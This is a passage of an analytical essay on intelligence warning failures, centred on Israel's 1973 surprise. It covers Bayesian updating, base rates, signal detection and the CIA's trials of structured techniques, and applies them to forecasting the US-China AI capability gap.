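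Egypt and Syria had worked to keep Israeli analysts complacent. According to Shlaim, they planted a story in a Lebanese newspaper about neglected Soviet equipment in the canal zone, welcomed American peace initiatives, and dug Syrian tanks into positions that looked defensive. He also counts the kidnapping of Soviet Jews by Palestinian gunmen in Austria as a planned distraction. An Israeli army investigation, described in The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir*, found that both governments knew how much weight Israel gave to estimates of Arab fear, so they fed it a glut of false information suggesting they were afraid. The deception could succeed just by giving Aman more evidence for what it already believed.

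Zeira had a way to test the Concept. Israel had placed battery-operated listening devices, which officials called the "special means", inside Egypt. He told the commission that he relied on them to give him an unambiguous sign if the analysts were wrong. But Aman ran them for only a few hours in the days before the war. By most accounts, which Zeira disputed, he had refused to switch them on earlier because he did not expect an attack and did not want to put them at risk. Other leaders heard of no unusual intercepts and took this as further evidence that Egypt was not about to attack.

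### The alert of spring 1973

Zeira's colleagues had a recent reason to trust him. In April 1973 Marwan sent a code word meaning war was imminent, and other reports pointed to an Egyptian attack in mid-May. Dayan and the chief of staff, David Elazar, began preparing the army under the code name Blue-White. Zeira argued that the Arabs would not attack because they knew they were not ready. The Egyptian army then stood down, and insiders praised him as the one general who had stayed calm.

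Most accounts say that Israel called up some of its reservists because of the alarm. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) uses minutes of government and general staff meetings to argue that they were called up for an Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. It says the other measures were mostly for the medium and long term. The army revised its war plans down to division level, and the government shared its analysis with the White House and the CIA. If this is right, the alarm added little to the cost of the call-up.

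The damage to Elazar's credibility was probably more important. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, reports that after May, Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. This report is second-hand, from a private communication by the scholar Michael Handel, but it fits the QOSHE essay's account that neither Dayan nor Elazar readily challenged Zeira afterwards. Elazar did not defer to Zeira completely. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* credits him with putting the regular army on high alert and reinforcing the front lines on 5 October, despite the low estimate. But he did not recommend calling up the reserves until the next morning.

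His deputy, Israel Tal, had urged him to call them up sooner. In Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War*, Tal says that mobilising for a war that never came would have wasted money and spoiled the reservists' holidays, while failing to mobilise for one that did come would have meant disaster. Tal was right about October, but his comparison leaves out the risk of escalation. Israeli leaders also feared that total mobilisation would itself lead to it, as Harkabi points out in *Interlude*.

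Historians still disagree about what happened in May. The traditional view is that Israel's preparations deterred an attack. The QOSHE essay says that Sadat intended to attack but agreed to wait because Assad needed time to absorb new Soviet weapons. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* rejects the traditional view, citing Egyptian memoirs, and argues that Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent. It says they were worried because the foreign aircraft had arrived and the Concept's condition seemed satisfied. The government told the army to prepare for a war at the end of the summer.

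The minutes are good evidence of what Israelis thought in the spring, but they cannot show what Sadat intended. The Egyptian army's behaviour fits a postponement slightly better than a false alarm, because many artillery units and much of the canal-bridging equipment stayed near the front when its exercise ended in May.

In either case, the absence of war in May was poor evidence for the Concept. An observer would have expected no war that month whether Egypt was still waiting for bombers or Sadat was waiting for Assad, so the diagnostic value was close to zero. Yet it raised Zeira's standing, and in October his colleagues relied on an assumption they had begun to abandon six months earlier.

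### Who or what was at fault

The Agranat Commission gave three reasons for the failure: Aman held stubbornly to the Concept, it misread numerous warning reports as a result, and Zeira had promised the army enough notice of an all-out war to call up the reserves in an orderly way. The commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise, but the army relied on it and had no detailed plan for its regular forces to hold both fronts alone after a surprise attack. Zeira's promise was therefore a second key assumption. If the army had planned for the promise to fail, an error about Egypt's intentions would have done less damage.

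The commission recommended removing Zeira, Shalev and Elazar, but it found that Dayan had behaved reasonably given the advice he received, and it praised Meir for deciding to mobilise. Critics thought it had protected the politicians, a view JTA reported under the headline *Agranat Report Seen as Whitewash of the Political Establishment*.

Shlaim accepts much of the commission's case against the Concept, but he thinks its members saw the signals more clearly than anyone could have at the time. He puts more weight on how Israeli intelligence was organised. Aman was the only body that produced national intelligence estimates, so ministers had no independent judgement to compare with Aman's, and he argues that this monopoly encouraged narrow and dogmatic thinking. The commission also criticised the arrangement and proposed that the foreign ministry and the Mossad make their own assessments.

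The United States had several intelligence agencies and was surprised too, but this is weaker evidence against this remedy than it first appears. *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (Penney, 2012) quotes an official US review, declassified in 2009, which called the intelligence before the war "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate". The CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency nevertheless based their view that war was unlikely mainly on Aman's estimate, so they were partly repeating a judgement they should have been checking.

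Some Americans did reach a different conclusion. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*, an intern at the National Security Agency decided in September that war was imminent, and others there gradually came to agree. But the agency had no authority to issue finished assessments, and the CIA was sceptical when the intern briefed it on 4 October. This supports Shlaim's argument, but a second agency is useful only if it reaches its view independently and somebody listens.

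Bar-Joseph's *The Watchman Fell Asleep* draws on secret protocols and previously undisclosed documents. It discusses bureaucracy and group pressure but emphasises "the human factor", the conduct of particular officers. In work with psychologists, Bar-Joseph has described Zeira as authoritarian in manner and strongly in need of firm answers. Danny Matt, a paratroop colonel, said after hearing Zeira lecture, "I would have preferred an intelligence chief less certain about things." The devices that stayed off and the five analysts whose views were never passed on outside the building fit Bar-Joseph's account better than a purely organisational one. Another intelligence chief could have run the devices for longer without any reform.

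Individuals explain only part of the failure. Zeira had been in the post for a year when the war began, and he inherited the Concept from research done before he arrived. Israel has also repeated the failure with different people in charge. *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026) finds many of the same patterns before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, including groupthink, contempt for the enemy and too much confidence in technology. Aman had set up a department after 1973 to argue against its own estimates, and that department was still operating in early 2023.

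That outcome would not surprise Betts, who argues that reorganisation cannot prevent intelligence failures. Reforms decay, evidence remains ambiguous, and every remedy either takes more time than leaders have or creates a new problem. Planning for the worst case would keep a country permanently on alert. Giving rival agencies an equal hearing strengthens bad arguments as well as good ones, and leaves a non-expert minister to choose between experts. He also observes that the reforms proposed in Israel closely resembled existing US institutions.

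One of his comparisons shows why reform is difficult. A US Senate committee criticised decision-makers for concentrating on the latest raw reports instead of considered analysis, a habit that contributed to the failure to foresee the Cyprus crisis of 1974. In October 1973 officials made the opposite mistake and ignored raw warnings because finished analysis contradicted them. A rule that corrected one of these errors would have made the other more likely.

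Betts is persuasive that no procedure will end surprise, and Shlaim agrees, but some procedures may still help, and some are less burdensome than others. Running the listening devices for a week would have put some equipment at risk, which was a small burden compared with permanent mobilisation. Doran objects on different grounds in *Hidden Calculation Behind Yom Kippur War*, arguing that even leaders who knew the attack was coming would have underestimated its force and might not have acted very differently. That may be true of the decision whether to strike first, but it is harder to believe of the decision to call up the reserves, which Meir made within hours of the warning.

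Warnings can also succeed in part. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) grades them by degree on three dimensions: how accurate and timely the analysis was, how well the warning was communicated within the organisation, and how receptive decision-makers were. Its cases do not include 1973, but the scale is useful there. Israel's analysis was poor until the last morning, when it correctly predicted the day of the attack but not the hour. Communication was worse, because the doubts of Aman's own experts did not reach the leadership. Receptiveness was fairly good, and Elazar's alert on 5 October was a partial success that a verdict of "failure" would hide. In Korea in 1950, by contrast, the judgement reached the people who needed it, but they kept advancing.

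### Rules for revising an assumption

Shlaim ends with safeguards for analysts, and four rules follow from them and from the events of 1973.

1. Write down each key assumption together with the observation that would end it. "Egypt needs sufficient air power" is too vague, because nobody can say when it has become false. "Egypt will not attack before it has a stated number of aircraft that can reach Israeli airfields" would have forced a decision when the Mirages arrived. A second entry should cover the possibility that the adversary no longer needs the missing item, for example if Egyptian troops began to practise a short advance under missile cover. Someone must also confirm that the means of observation is working, since silence from a device that is switched off says nothing about Egypt.

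2. Date the assumption and give it an expiry date. Sadat changed his plan about a year before the war. A review every six months would have obliged Aman to look for fresh evidence that he still wanted what he had wanted in 1971. It might not have found any, but it would have known that its best evidence was old.

3. Give someone the task of attacking it. Shlaim takes his conditions for this job from the political psychologist Joseph de Rivera: the critics should be competent people whom the leadership trusts, they should present their case regularly, they should hear back, and they should have the authority to make leaders state their assumptions. Israel's experience in 2023 suggests that the post alone achieves little, so the critic should also be able to order a test, such as turning on the devices.

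4. Never let one assumption be the sole reason for dismissing several indications. An analyst can check this by crossing the assumption out and explaining each item again. On 5 October the exercise would still have accounted for the Egyptian convoys, though hardly for the Syrian tanks and not at all for the departing Soviet families. Once several items lose their explanation together, the analyst should reopen the assumption before dismissing any more of them.

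In AI, the assumption that export controls alone determine the gap between the United States and China deserves this treatment. An observer could write in December 2026: "China's lag depends on its access to advanced chips, and will stay above four months while US controls hold." Analysts would drop the assumption if a Chinese model matched, on held-out tests, a US model less than four months old, with no sign of a large new supply of chips. They would also drop it if the lag changed by several months, in either direction, while chip supplies hardly moved. The entry would expire at the end of March 2027, and the person assigned to attack it should have had no part in designing the controls. That person should first ask whether Chinese developers have found a way to manage with the chips they have, as Sadat did with his missiles, perhaps through cheaper training methods or distillation. If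 analysts then dismiss a strong test score, a report of low training costs and evidence of distillation because they believe China lacks the chips, they should suspend the assumption and reassess all three without it.

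## How to weigh indicators with probability theory

An analyst who has stopped trusting an assumption, as Israeli intelligence should have done by 5 October 1973, still has to weigh the evidence. Bayes' rule, from probability theory, can be used to calculate how far each sign should move a forecast, but people have to supply the probabilities.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Write P(A) for the probability of some future A before a new piece of evidence E arrives, P(E | A) for the probability of seeing E if A is true, and P(A | E) for the probability of A once the observer has seen E. The chance that A is true and E appears is P(A) × P(E | A). It is also P(E) × P(A | E), because it makes no difference which of the two we consider first. Setting the expressions equal and dividing by P(E) gives Bayes' rule:

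P(A | E) = P(A) × P(E | A) ÷ P(E)

A rival future B has an equation of the same form. Dividing the equation for A by the equation for B removes P(E), which is usually hard to estimate, and leaves the odds form:

P(A | E) ÷ P(B | E) = [P(A) ÷ P(B)] × [P(E | A) ÷ P(E | B)]

On the left are the revised odds of A against B. On the right, the prior odds come first and the likelihood ratio second.

Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes CIA tests of this formula. Analysts estimated the initial odds, then judged only the likelihood ratio of each new item, while a computer stored the odds and multiplied them by each ratio. If troops are twice as likely to move to a border before a war as when no war is coming, the ratio is 2, and a troop movement changes the odds of war from 1:4 (20%) to 1:2 (33%). One attraction of the method was that analysts had to suppose each hypothesis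 true in turn and ask how likely the evidence would then be, so they did not have to keep defending an opinion about which hypothesis was right.

An observation that is equally likely under every future has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose a US laboratory announces a model that breaks every record, and an observer thinks this had a 95% chance of happening whether the American lead was widening, steady or vanishing. The announcement should not change the observer's odds among the three. The same would be true if the chance had been 1% in each case, because even a rare event is evidence only if its probability differs between the futures.

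Instead of multiplying ratios, analysts can add their logarithms, which is often easier by hand. The statistician I. J. Good recounts in *Weight of Evidence* how Alan Turing used this method in 1941 at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. Turing's unit, the deciban, is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so a ratio of 10 is worth 10 decibans and a ratio of 2 about 3. In Good's view, one deciban, a ratio of about 5 to 4, was the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive. If so, the difference between a ratio of 3.0 and one of 3.2 is too small for analysts to judge, and arguing over it wastes time.

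### Three futures and two tests

The numbers below are made up for illustration. An observer starts with a 30% chance of a widening lead, 50% for a steady lag and 20% for convergence. The first calculation updates these probabilities after a Chinese developer publishes tests showing its own model slightly behind the best US model. The second starts from the same probabilities and updates them after an outside group's held-out test shows a large gap.

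| | Widening lead | Steady lag | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Chance that the developer's own tests show a small gap | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Revised probability after that result | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Chance that a held-out test shows a large gap | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Revised probability after that result alone | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.03 |

Each number in the third row is the prior times the chance below it (0.18, 0.35 and 0.16), divided by the sum of those products, 0.69. The last row comes from the products 0.15, 0.20 and 0.01 in the same way, and adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.

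The developer's result barely changes the probabilities. Developers choose which tests to publish, so a small published gap is likely under all three futures. The held-out result is ten times as likely under a widening lead as under convergence, and it cuts the chance of convergence from 20% to 3%. But it is only 1.25 times as likely under a widening lead as under a steady lag, which is right at Good's limit of perception. A press report that "China is falling behind" would be a poor reading of the result, because it does little to distinguish a widening lead from a steady lag.

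### Base rates

Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening in a given period. An indicator goes off 80% of the time when the event is coming (the hit rate) and 10% of the time when it is not (the false-alarm rate). In 1,000 such periods, the event happens 50 times on average, and the indicator goes off before 40 of them. It also goes off in 95 of the 950 periods without the event. So 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, are true. A faster way to get the same answer is to multiply the prior odds of 1 to 19 by 8, the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which gives odds of 8 to 19.

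Even an excellent indicator can give mostly false alarms when the event it detects is rare. *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011) gives the example of a drug test with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate in a firm where 2% of employees use drugs. Only 28% of those who test positive are users. Because there are 49 non-users for every user, even a 5% false-alarm rate produces more false positives than true ones.

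A prior also depends on which group of cases the analyst counts. In Good's example of a criminal trial, the accused has a much smaller initial probability of guilt if treated as a random person in the world than as a resident of the village where the crime took place. For AI, an analyst might count how often China's lag has moved by several months within a year, or how often a follower has overtaken the leader in any advanced technology. The two counts could easily give different priors, and an honest analyst would report both.

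### When several signs are really one

We can multiply the likelihood ratios of two indicators only if the indicators are independent under each future, meaning that once we suppose a particular future is true, seeing one does not change the chance of seeing the other. Two independent indicators that each have a ratio of 4 have a combined ratio of 16, which would raise a prior of 20% to 80%. If the second indicator is a copy of the first, the combined ratio stays at 4 and the probability rises only to 50%.

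The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) adds an intermediate case, in which two newspapers that rely on one wire report provide more evidence than two copies of one paper but less than two separate investigations. Most evidence about AI is like this intermediate case. If ten news sites report a four-month gap and all of them took the figure from Epoch AI, the observer has one measurement. If two groups test the same Chinese model on different questions, their results are worth more than one measurement but probably less than two, since both groups could have used an outdated version.

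Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. If the errors of k sources follow a bell curve and share a correlation ρ, the equivalent number is k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]. With a correlation of 0.5, two sources are equivalent to 1.33 independent ones, so two likelihood ratios of 4 combine to about 6.3. A hundred such sources are equivalent to slightly less than two independent ones.

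*Honey authenticity* suggests that laboratory tests of adulterated honey count only one of two findings that seem strongly correlated. This rule protects against overconfidence but can throw away good evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built artificial cases in which each source issues three reports and each report is right 65% of the time. When all three agree, they are worth 3 independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 at a dependence of 0.3, 1.3 at 0.6, and 1 if they are copies. The researchers then told several AI models to count each source once. In the cases with unrelated errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction every time, and doing so moved their answers further from the correct probability.

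Without such an instruction, people usually make the opposite error. *Majority rules*, a review of psychological experiments, finds that people consistently ignore correlations between the opinions they hear. AI tools that summarise news for analysts can make the same mistake. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Gemini Pro judged false claims about invented people to be true 11% of the time after one report and 59% after three identical copies, although it could have answered "unsure". Telling the models that the copies came from one source helped only some of them. It is safer to trace each item to its origin before asking a person or a machine to weigh it.

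Dependence can also come from a hypothesis that covers too much. Zlotnick gives the case of a large country that threatens a small neighbour, where "no invasion" includes both calm and heavy pressure short of war. Suppose troop movements have an 80% chance before an invasion, 70% under heavy pressure and 5% in calm. If pressure and calm start out equally likely, the average chance without an invasion is 37.5%, and the movements have a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. But by the time the troops move, threats and military alerts have already ruled out calm. The ratio is then only 1.14, so the movements barely raise the odds of an invasion, even though they look like strong evidence in hindsight.

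"Steady lag" has the same weakness because it covers lags from 4 to 12 months. A measured gap of 11 months is much more likely if the true lag is 10 months than if it is 5, so its probability under "steady lag" depends on what earlier tests have shown. An analyst can handle this by splitting the category into, say, 4 to 8 and 8 to 12 months, doing the calculation for each part, and adding the results.

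### Signs that someone can fake

Suppose an honest developer would publish near-frontier scores 80% of the time under convergence and 10% of the time otherwise, a likelihood ratio of 8. If the developer finds a way to publish near-frontier scores in half the cases where its honest scores would be poor, the probabilities rise to 90% and 55%, and the ratio falls to about 1.6. If it can do this in every such case, it will publish near-frontier scores with or without convergence, and the ratio will be 1.

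Developers fake a sign less often when it is harder to fake. Choosing favourable tests is easy. Scoring well on a held-out test is hard to fake, because the developer needs either a strong model or stolen questions, and a downloadable model is harder still to fake, because any outsider can check it. These two signs therefore keep more of their value as evidence. So does a huge data centre as a sign that a developer intends to train large models, though the building could be half empty.

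Weak performance, by contrast, is easy to fake, because a developer that wants to avoid attention can keep its best model private and let outsiders test an older one. In the example above, the observer assumed only a 5% chance of a large gap on the held-out test if capabilities had converged. If Chinese developers might be holding back their best work, 25% could be more realistic, and the same result would then leave the probability of convergence at 12.5% instead of 3%.

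Analysts also have to judge whether a source is honest, and their existing beliefs affect that judgement. Before the crisis of 1962, Cuban refugees reported seeing missile-like objects near Havana. Zlotnick points out that an analyst might have doubted them mainly because a Soviet missile deployment seemed foolish, in which case the reports could not change the analyst's mind. Rating a source on its past record before reading its latest report would reduce this problem.

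### Silence

If seeing an indicator makes a future more likely, not seeing it must make that future less likely. The likelihood ratio for not seeing it is (1 − H) ÷ (1 − F), where H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. For the indicator with rates of 80% and 10%, this ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22, so not seeing the indicator lowers the probability from 5% to about 1.2%.

Such numbers can be checked against a result of Turing's, reported by Good, that the likelihood ratio in favour of a false hypothesis averages exactly 1 over all possible outcomes. Here, if no event is coming, there is a 10% chance of an alarm with a ratio of 8 and a 90% chance of silence with a ratio of 0.22, so the average is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. An analyst breaks this rule by saying that a Chinese release would show China catching up and that the absence of one would show it hiding something even better.

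These calculations assume that someone is collecting the information. If collection works only a quarter of the time, the indicator catches 20% of events and gives false alarms in 2.5% of quiet periods. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.82 and lowers the probability from 5% to only 4.1%. If collection never works, the ratio is 1, as it was for the Israeli listening devices while they were switched off. For AI, silence from a monitor who checks download sites every day is much stronger evidence that nothing has happened than silence from one who relies on English-language news.

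### Evidence that ages and evidence that acts

Likelihood ratios do not stay valid for ever. In the summer of 1962 Soviet leaders said publicly that their military aid to Cuba was only defensive. Zlotnick observes that even an analyst who believed them should not have treated the promise as permanent, since governments change their minds. A Chinese company that promises to keep publishing its models may also change its mind. Evidence therefore needs a date and regular review, as key assumptions do, and its likelihood ratio should move towards 1 as it ages.

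Some events both give evidence about the future and change it. In 1962, President Kennedy warned Moscow against putting missiles in Cuba. He was more likely to issue the warnings if a shipment was imminent, but he also hoped they would prevent one. Applying Bayes' rule mechanically would count only the first effect. To account for both, Zlotnick suggests imagining that the odds were even before the news, asking what they would be after it, and using the answer as the ratio in Bayes' rule. A new US restriction on chip exports needs the same treatment, because officials may have imposed it after seeing China catch up, but it may also slow China down.

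### When a probability is high enough to act

Let C be the cost of acting when nothing happens, and L the loss from failing to act when the event comes. If the probability of the event is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C in needless effort, and waiting has an expected cost of p × L. Acting is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

p > C ÷ (C + L)

With C = 1 and L = 9, the threshold is 10%. In the base-rate example, an official should therefore do nothing at the prior of 5% and relax if silence lowers the probability to 1.2%. If the alarm raises it to 30%, the official should act, even though the alarm is probably false.

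Medical theorists use the same rule to decide when a doctor should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) derive it from the values of four outcomes: treated or untreated, with or without the disease. They note that doctors have not widely adopted it, partly because its thresholds differ from those seen in practice. They also warn against counting one outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the losses. An official makes a similar mistake by raising the probability of a cyber attack because the damage would be terrible, then counting that damage again in L.

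People who refuse to put a number on L can often say at what probability they would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* shows how to infer the trade-off from that threshold. A man who would have a biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20%, but not if it were lower, must think a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Asking a laboratory at what probability of theft it would delay a release would similarly show how it weighs a theft it failed to prevent against an unnecessary delay.

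### Hits against false alarms

Radar operators in the Second World War had to decide whether a faint trace was an aircraft, and signal detection theory grew out of that problem. The theory separates how well the evidence distinguishes a real event from background noise from how strong the evidence must be before the observer raises an alarm. A simple percentage of correct answers mixes the two.

The usual measure of the former is d′, the distance between the average strength of the evidence with and without an event, in units of its random spread. For bell-curve noise, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations. The indicator with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has a d′ of about 2.1. Moving the alarm threshold doesn't change d′, but any move that increases hits also increases false alarms.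 The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) is the curve of all the pairs of hit and false-alarm rates that different thresholds produce.

The table shows three points on that curve for an event with a 5% base rate. The costs are for 100 periods with C = 1.

| Policy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is true | Cost if L = 9 | Cost if L = 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0% | 0% | – | 45 | 245 |
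| Strict threshold | 50% | 1.7% | 61% | 24 | 124 |
| Middle threshold | 80% | 10% | 30% | 19 | 59 |
| Lenient threshold | 95% | 32% | 14% | 32 | 42 |
| Always act | 100% | 100% | 5% | 95 | 95 |

The strict policy doesn't have the lowest loss in either column, even though it has the highest share of alarms that come true. When a miss is 49 times as bad as a needless response, about six out of seven alarms are false under the policy with the lowest loss of the five.

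McClelland argues that a famous mistake tends to shift the threshold for acting without improving the evidence. US intelligence missed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then wrongly reported that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Fourteen months later the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland can only infer that the attack on the *Stark* made the *Vincennes* crew quicker to fire, but experiments show that people adjust their thresholds when the consequences of misses or false alarms change.

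Two studies of weather warnings suggest moving the threshold in opposite directions. Roulston and Smith (2004) found that if people stop responding after too many false alarms, a forecaster should wait for a higher probability than the simple rule requires. The chief of staff Elazar's loss of influence after the alert of May 1973 is an example of such damage. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, shows that a user who cares most about avoiding a disastrous total loss should accept more false alarms. In his example, the best false-alarm rate is 8% for minimizing average loss and 23% for protecting against unusually bad months. For AI, these findings support a low threshold for cheap, unpublicized measures, such as repeating a safety test, and a higher one for public warnings, which people might learn to ignore.

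### Guessed numbers, missing futures and new events

Critics of the CIA's tests said that analysts would never agree on exact ratios and that it was unnatural to express beliefs as numbers. The reply, according to Zlotnick, was that analysts disagree just as much when they use words, though less visibly, and that people have always put numbers on uncertain events when they bet. He concedes that Bayes' rule cannot repair a bad judgement about a single item. It only guards against errors in combining the separate judgements into a conclusion.

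Good considered ranges of probability more fundamental than single values, and ranges also show which guesses matter. If the prior in the base-rate example could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, the alarm leaves a probability between 14% and 47%. That whole range is above the 10% threshold, so the uncertainty about the prior doesn't change what the official should do. In the held-out test, the decision does depend on the guess. With the same threshold for precautions against convergence, the official should stand down if a large measured gap has a 5% chance under convergence and act if it has a 25% chance, with the switch at about 19%. Finding out whether Chinese developers are hiding their best models is therefore worth expensive research, unlike refining the prior to a second decimal place.

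A harder problem is a future that nobody has listed, because Bayes' rule divides 100% of the probability among the listed futures and so can't warn of any other. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a guide for intelligence analysts, notes that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities and can't reach the right answer if it isn't on their list. In 1973, the missing hypothesis was that Egypt would fight a limited war without long-range bombers.

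The usual remedy is to add a residual hypothesis, "none of these". Suppose it starts at 5%, and something happens that had only a 2% chance under every listed future but perhaps a 30% chance under some unlisted one. The residual rises to 44%, and the analyst should stop updating and write a new list. The 30% is little more than a guess, because the analyst can't say what to expect from an unknown future. The 2% is the more reliable evidence that the list is incomplete. The three leadership answers cover every possible lag, so here the residual belongs among the explanations for a lag, such as chips, theft or better training methods.

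Events without precedent have no base rate, but an official can still calculate the prior below which an alarm would not justify action. If the alarm has a likelihood ratio of 8 and the official acts when the probability reaches 10%, that prior is about 1.4%. Two experts who put the chance of a sudden convergence at 3% and 15% should therefore both respond to the alarm, even though their estimates differ by a factor of five.

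## Experiments and trials of warning methods

Between 1967 and 1976, the CIA tried using Bayes' rule on real intelligence questions. Psychologists have since run experiments on a simpler technique that many agencies teach instead. Forecasting tournaments have produced better evidence than either the CIA trials or these experiments. Of all these methods, indicator lists have been tested the least.

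### The CIA's trials of Bayes' rule

Zlotnick saw two ways to test the rule, both awkward. Researchers could replay an old crisis using the reports available at the time, but knowing how it ended could affect their likelihood ratios. Or they could apply the rule to current events. This removes hindsight, but most trials end with nothing happening because one week is usually much like the next. If a surprise comes in one period out of twenty, collecting ten surprises takes about 200 periods.

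Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes a trial on current events. In August 1969 several US intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably launch a major attack on China within a month. On 30 August six senior CIA analysts, each from a different office, estimated the chance of an attack in September at 20%, 20%, 25%, 35%, 40% and 85%.

Every week the analysts gave an overall estimate. They also listed the events that had influenced them, and the organisers merged these into one list without duplicates. Each analyst then judged how likely each event would be if an attack were coming and if it were not, and a version of Bayes' rule turned these judgements into a second estimate.

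No attack came, so the lower estimates were more accurate. The calculated estimates were always lower than the intuitive ones for five of the six analysts, and always higher for the analyst who started at 85%. The result is thin evidence for the method, because all six analysts were forecasting the same event and any procedure that lowered their estimates would have looked good when nothing happened.

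The trial was more clearly useful as a record of how analysts weighed the evidence. Analysts had been accusing one another of overlooking crucial facts, and nobody could check. With the record, anyone could see that one analyst had treated the Soviet premier's visit to Peking as irrelevant, while another had treated it as strong evidence against war. Fisk thought this record might justify the method even if its forecasts were no better.

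Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes how the CIA's Office of Political Research later made the procedure routine. The office produced regular reports on a possible North Vietnamese offensive, Sino-Soviet fighting and, from autumn 1974 to June 1976, a new Arab-Israeli war. Analysts submitted items of evidence, a coordinator combined them, and each analyst scored the full list alone. Reports were at least three days old when they reached readers, which was too slow for a crisis.

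Most items of evidence moved the estimates very little. In Schweitzer's worked example, Israel's finance minister says that the economy is one of war and scarcity. An analyst judges that the minister would be 99% likely to say this if Israel were planning an attack and 80% likely if it were not. The statement therefore raises the analyst's estimate of the chance of an attack from 10% to only 12%.

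Schweitzer reports that the calculations moved towards "no hostilities" earlier than the analysts' intuition did. But none of the hostilities on the list happened in the period studied, and he accepted that the method's predictive value would be hard to know until one did. The CIA's published trials therefore did not test whether the method could warn of a real attack.

Two of the office's fixes are worth copying. When the charts showed each analyst's name, a few analysts skewed their scores to get the result they wanted. The office made those charts anonymous and gave analysts a separate, signed chart for their hunches. A panel on AI whose members work for laboratories or export-control agencies would face the same temptation. The office also noticed that reports cover changes and rarely mention what has stayed the same, so the coordinator sometimes asked how likely it was that *only* these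 events would occur under each hypothesis. This let analysts count the absence of other events as evidence.

### Two standard techniques

Few analysts took up Bayes' rule. Agencies instead teach "structured analytic techniques", which break a judgement into written steps. Two of them matter here.

To use an indicator list, or list of signposts, analysts first describe each possible future in enough detail to identify what would have to happen before it, and what probably would. They remove anything that nobody could observe or that they would expect equally in every future. Then they assign each remaining item to someone, check the list at fixed intervals and record what has changed. Finally, they judge afresh which future is arriving, but the technique gives no rule for making that judgement.

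Analysis of competing hypotheses is a grid devised by the CIA analyst Richards Heuer. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process" and divides it into eight steps:

1. List all the hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who disagree.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments, including things that are missing.
3. Draw a grid with hypotheses as columns and evidence as rows. Working along each row, mark whether the item is consistent with each hypothesis.
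4. Refine the grid, and delete items that fit every hypothesis equally well.
5. Rank the hypotheses by trying to disprove them. The one with the least evidence against it comes first.
6. Check how far the ranking depends on a few items that could be wrong or deceptive.
7. Report the likelihood of all the hypotheses, not only the winner.
8. Name future events that would show the ranking to be wrong.

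Step 8 produces an indicator list, so the two techniques are often used together.

In a common software version, analysts rate each item's credibility and relevance, and the program turns "inconsistent" marks into penalties. "Consistent" marks count for nothing. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, use the example of a graffiti suspect who is either a gang member or a street artist:

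| Evidence | Credibility and relevance | Gang member | Street artist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background check: "likely" a street artist | Medium | −2 | 0 |
| Informant of unknown reliability: street artist | Low | −0.5 | 0 |
| Completely reliable informant: gang member | High | 0 | −4 |
| Total | | −2.5 | −4 |

"Gang member" ranks first in the grid because its total is less negative. Bayes' rule produces the same ranking but also gives a probability, which the grid does not. If someone reads "likely" as 75% and trusts the first informant 55% of the time and the second 95%, the probability of "gang member" is 84%.

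The grid can also lose information that matters. Take the invented held-out result from the discussion of Bayes' rule, which was slightly more likely under a widening lead than under a steady lag, and very unlikely under convergence. An analyst would probably mark it consistent with the first two and very inconsistent with the third. A widening lead and a steady lag would then both score zero, although Bayes' rule gave them probabilities of 42% and 56%. The grid leaves out the prior probabilities that separate them.

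### What happened when researchers tested the grid

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, ran the most direct test. They randomly divided 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation into two groups. One group had half a day's training in the grid and then used it, while the other worked however they liked. Most of the analysts were fairly new to the job, with an average of 14 months' experience.

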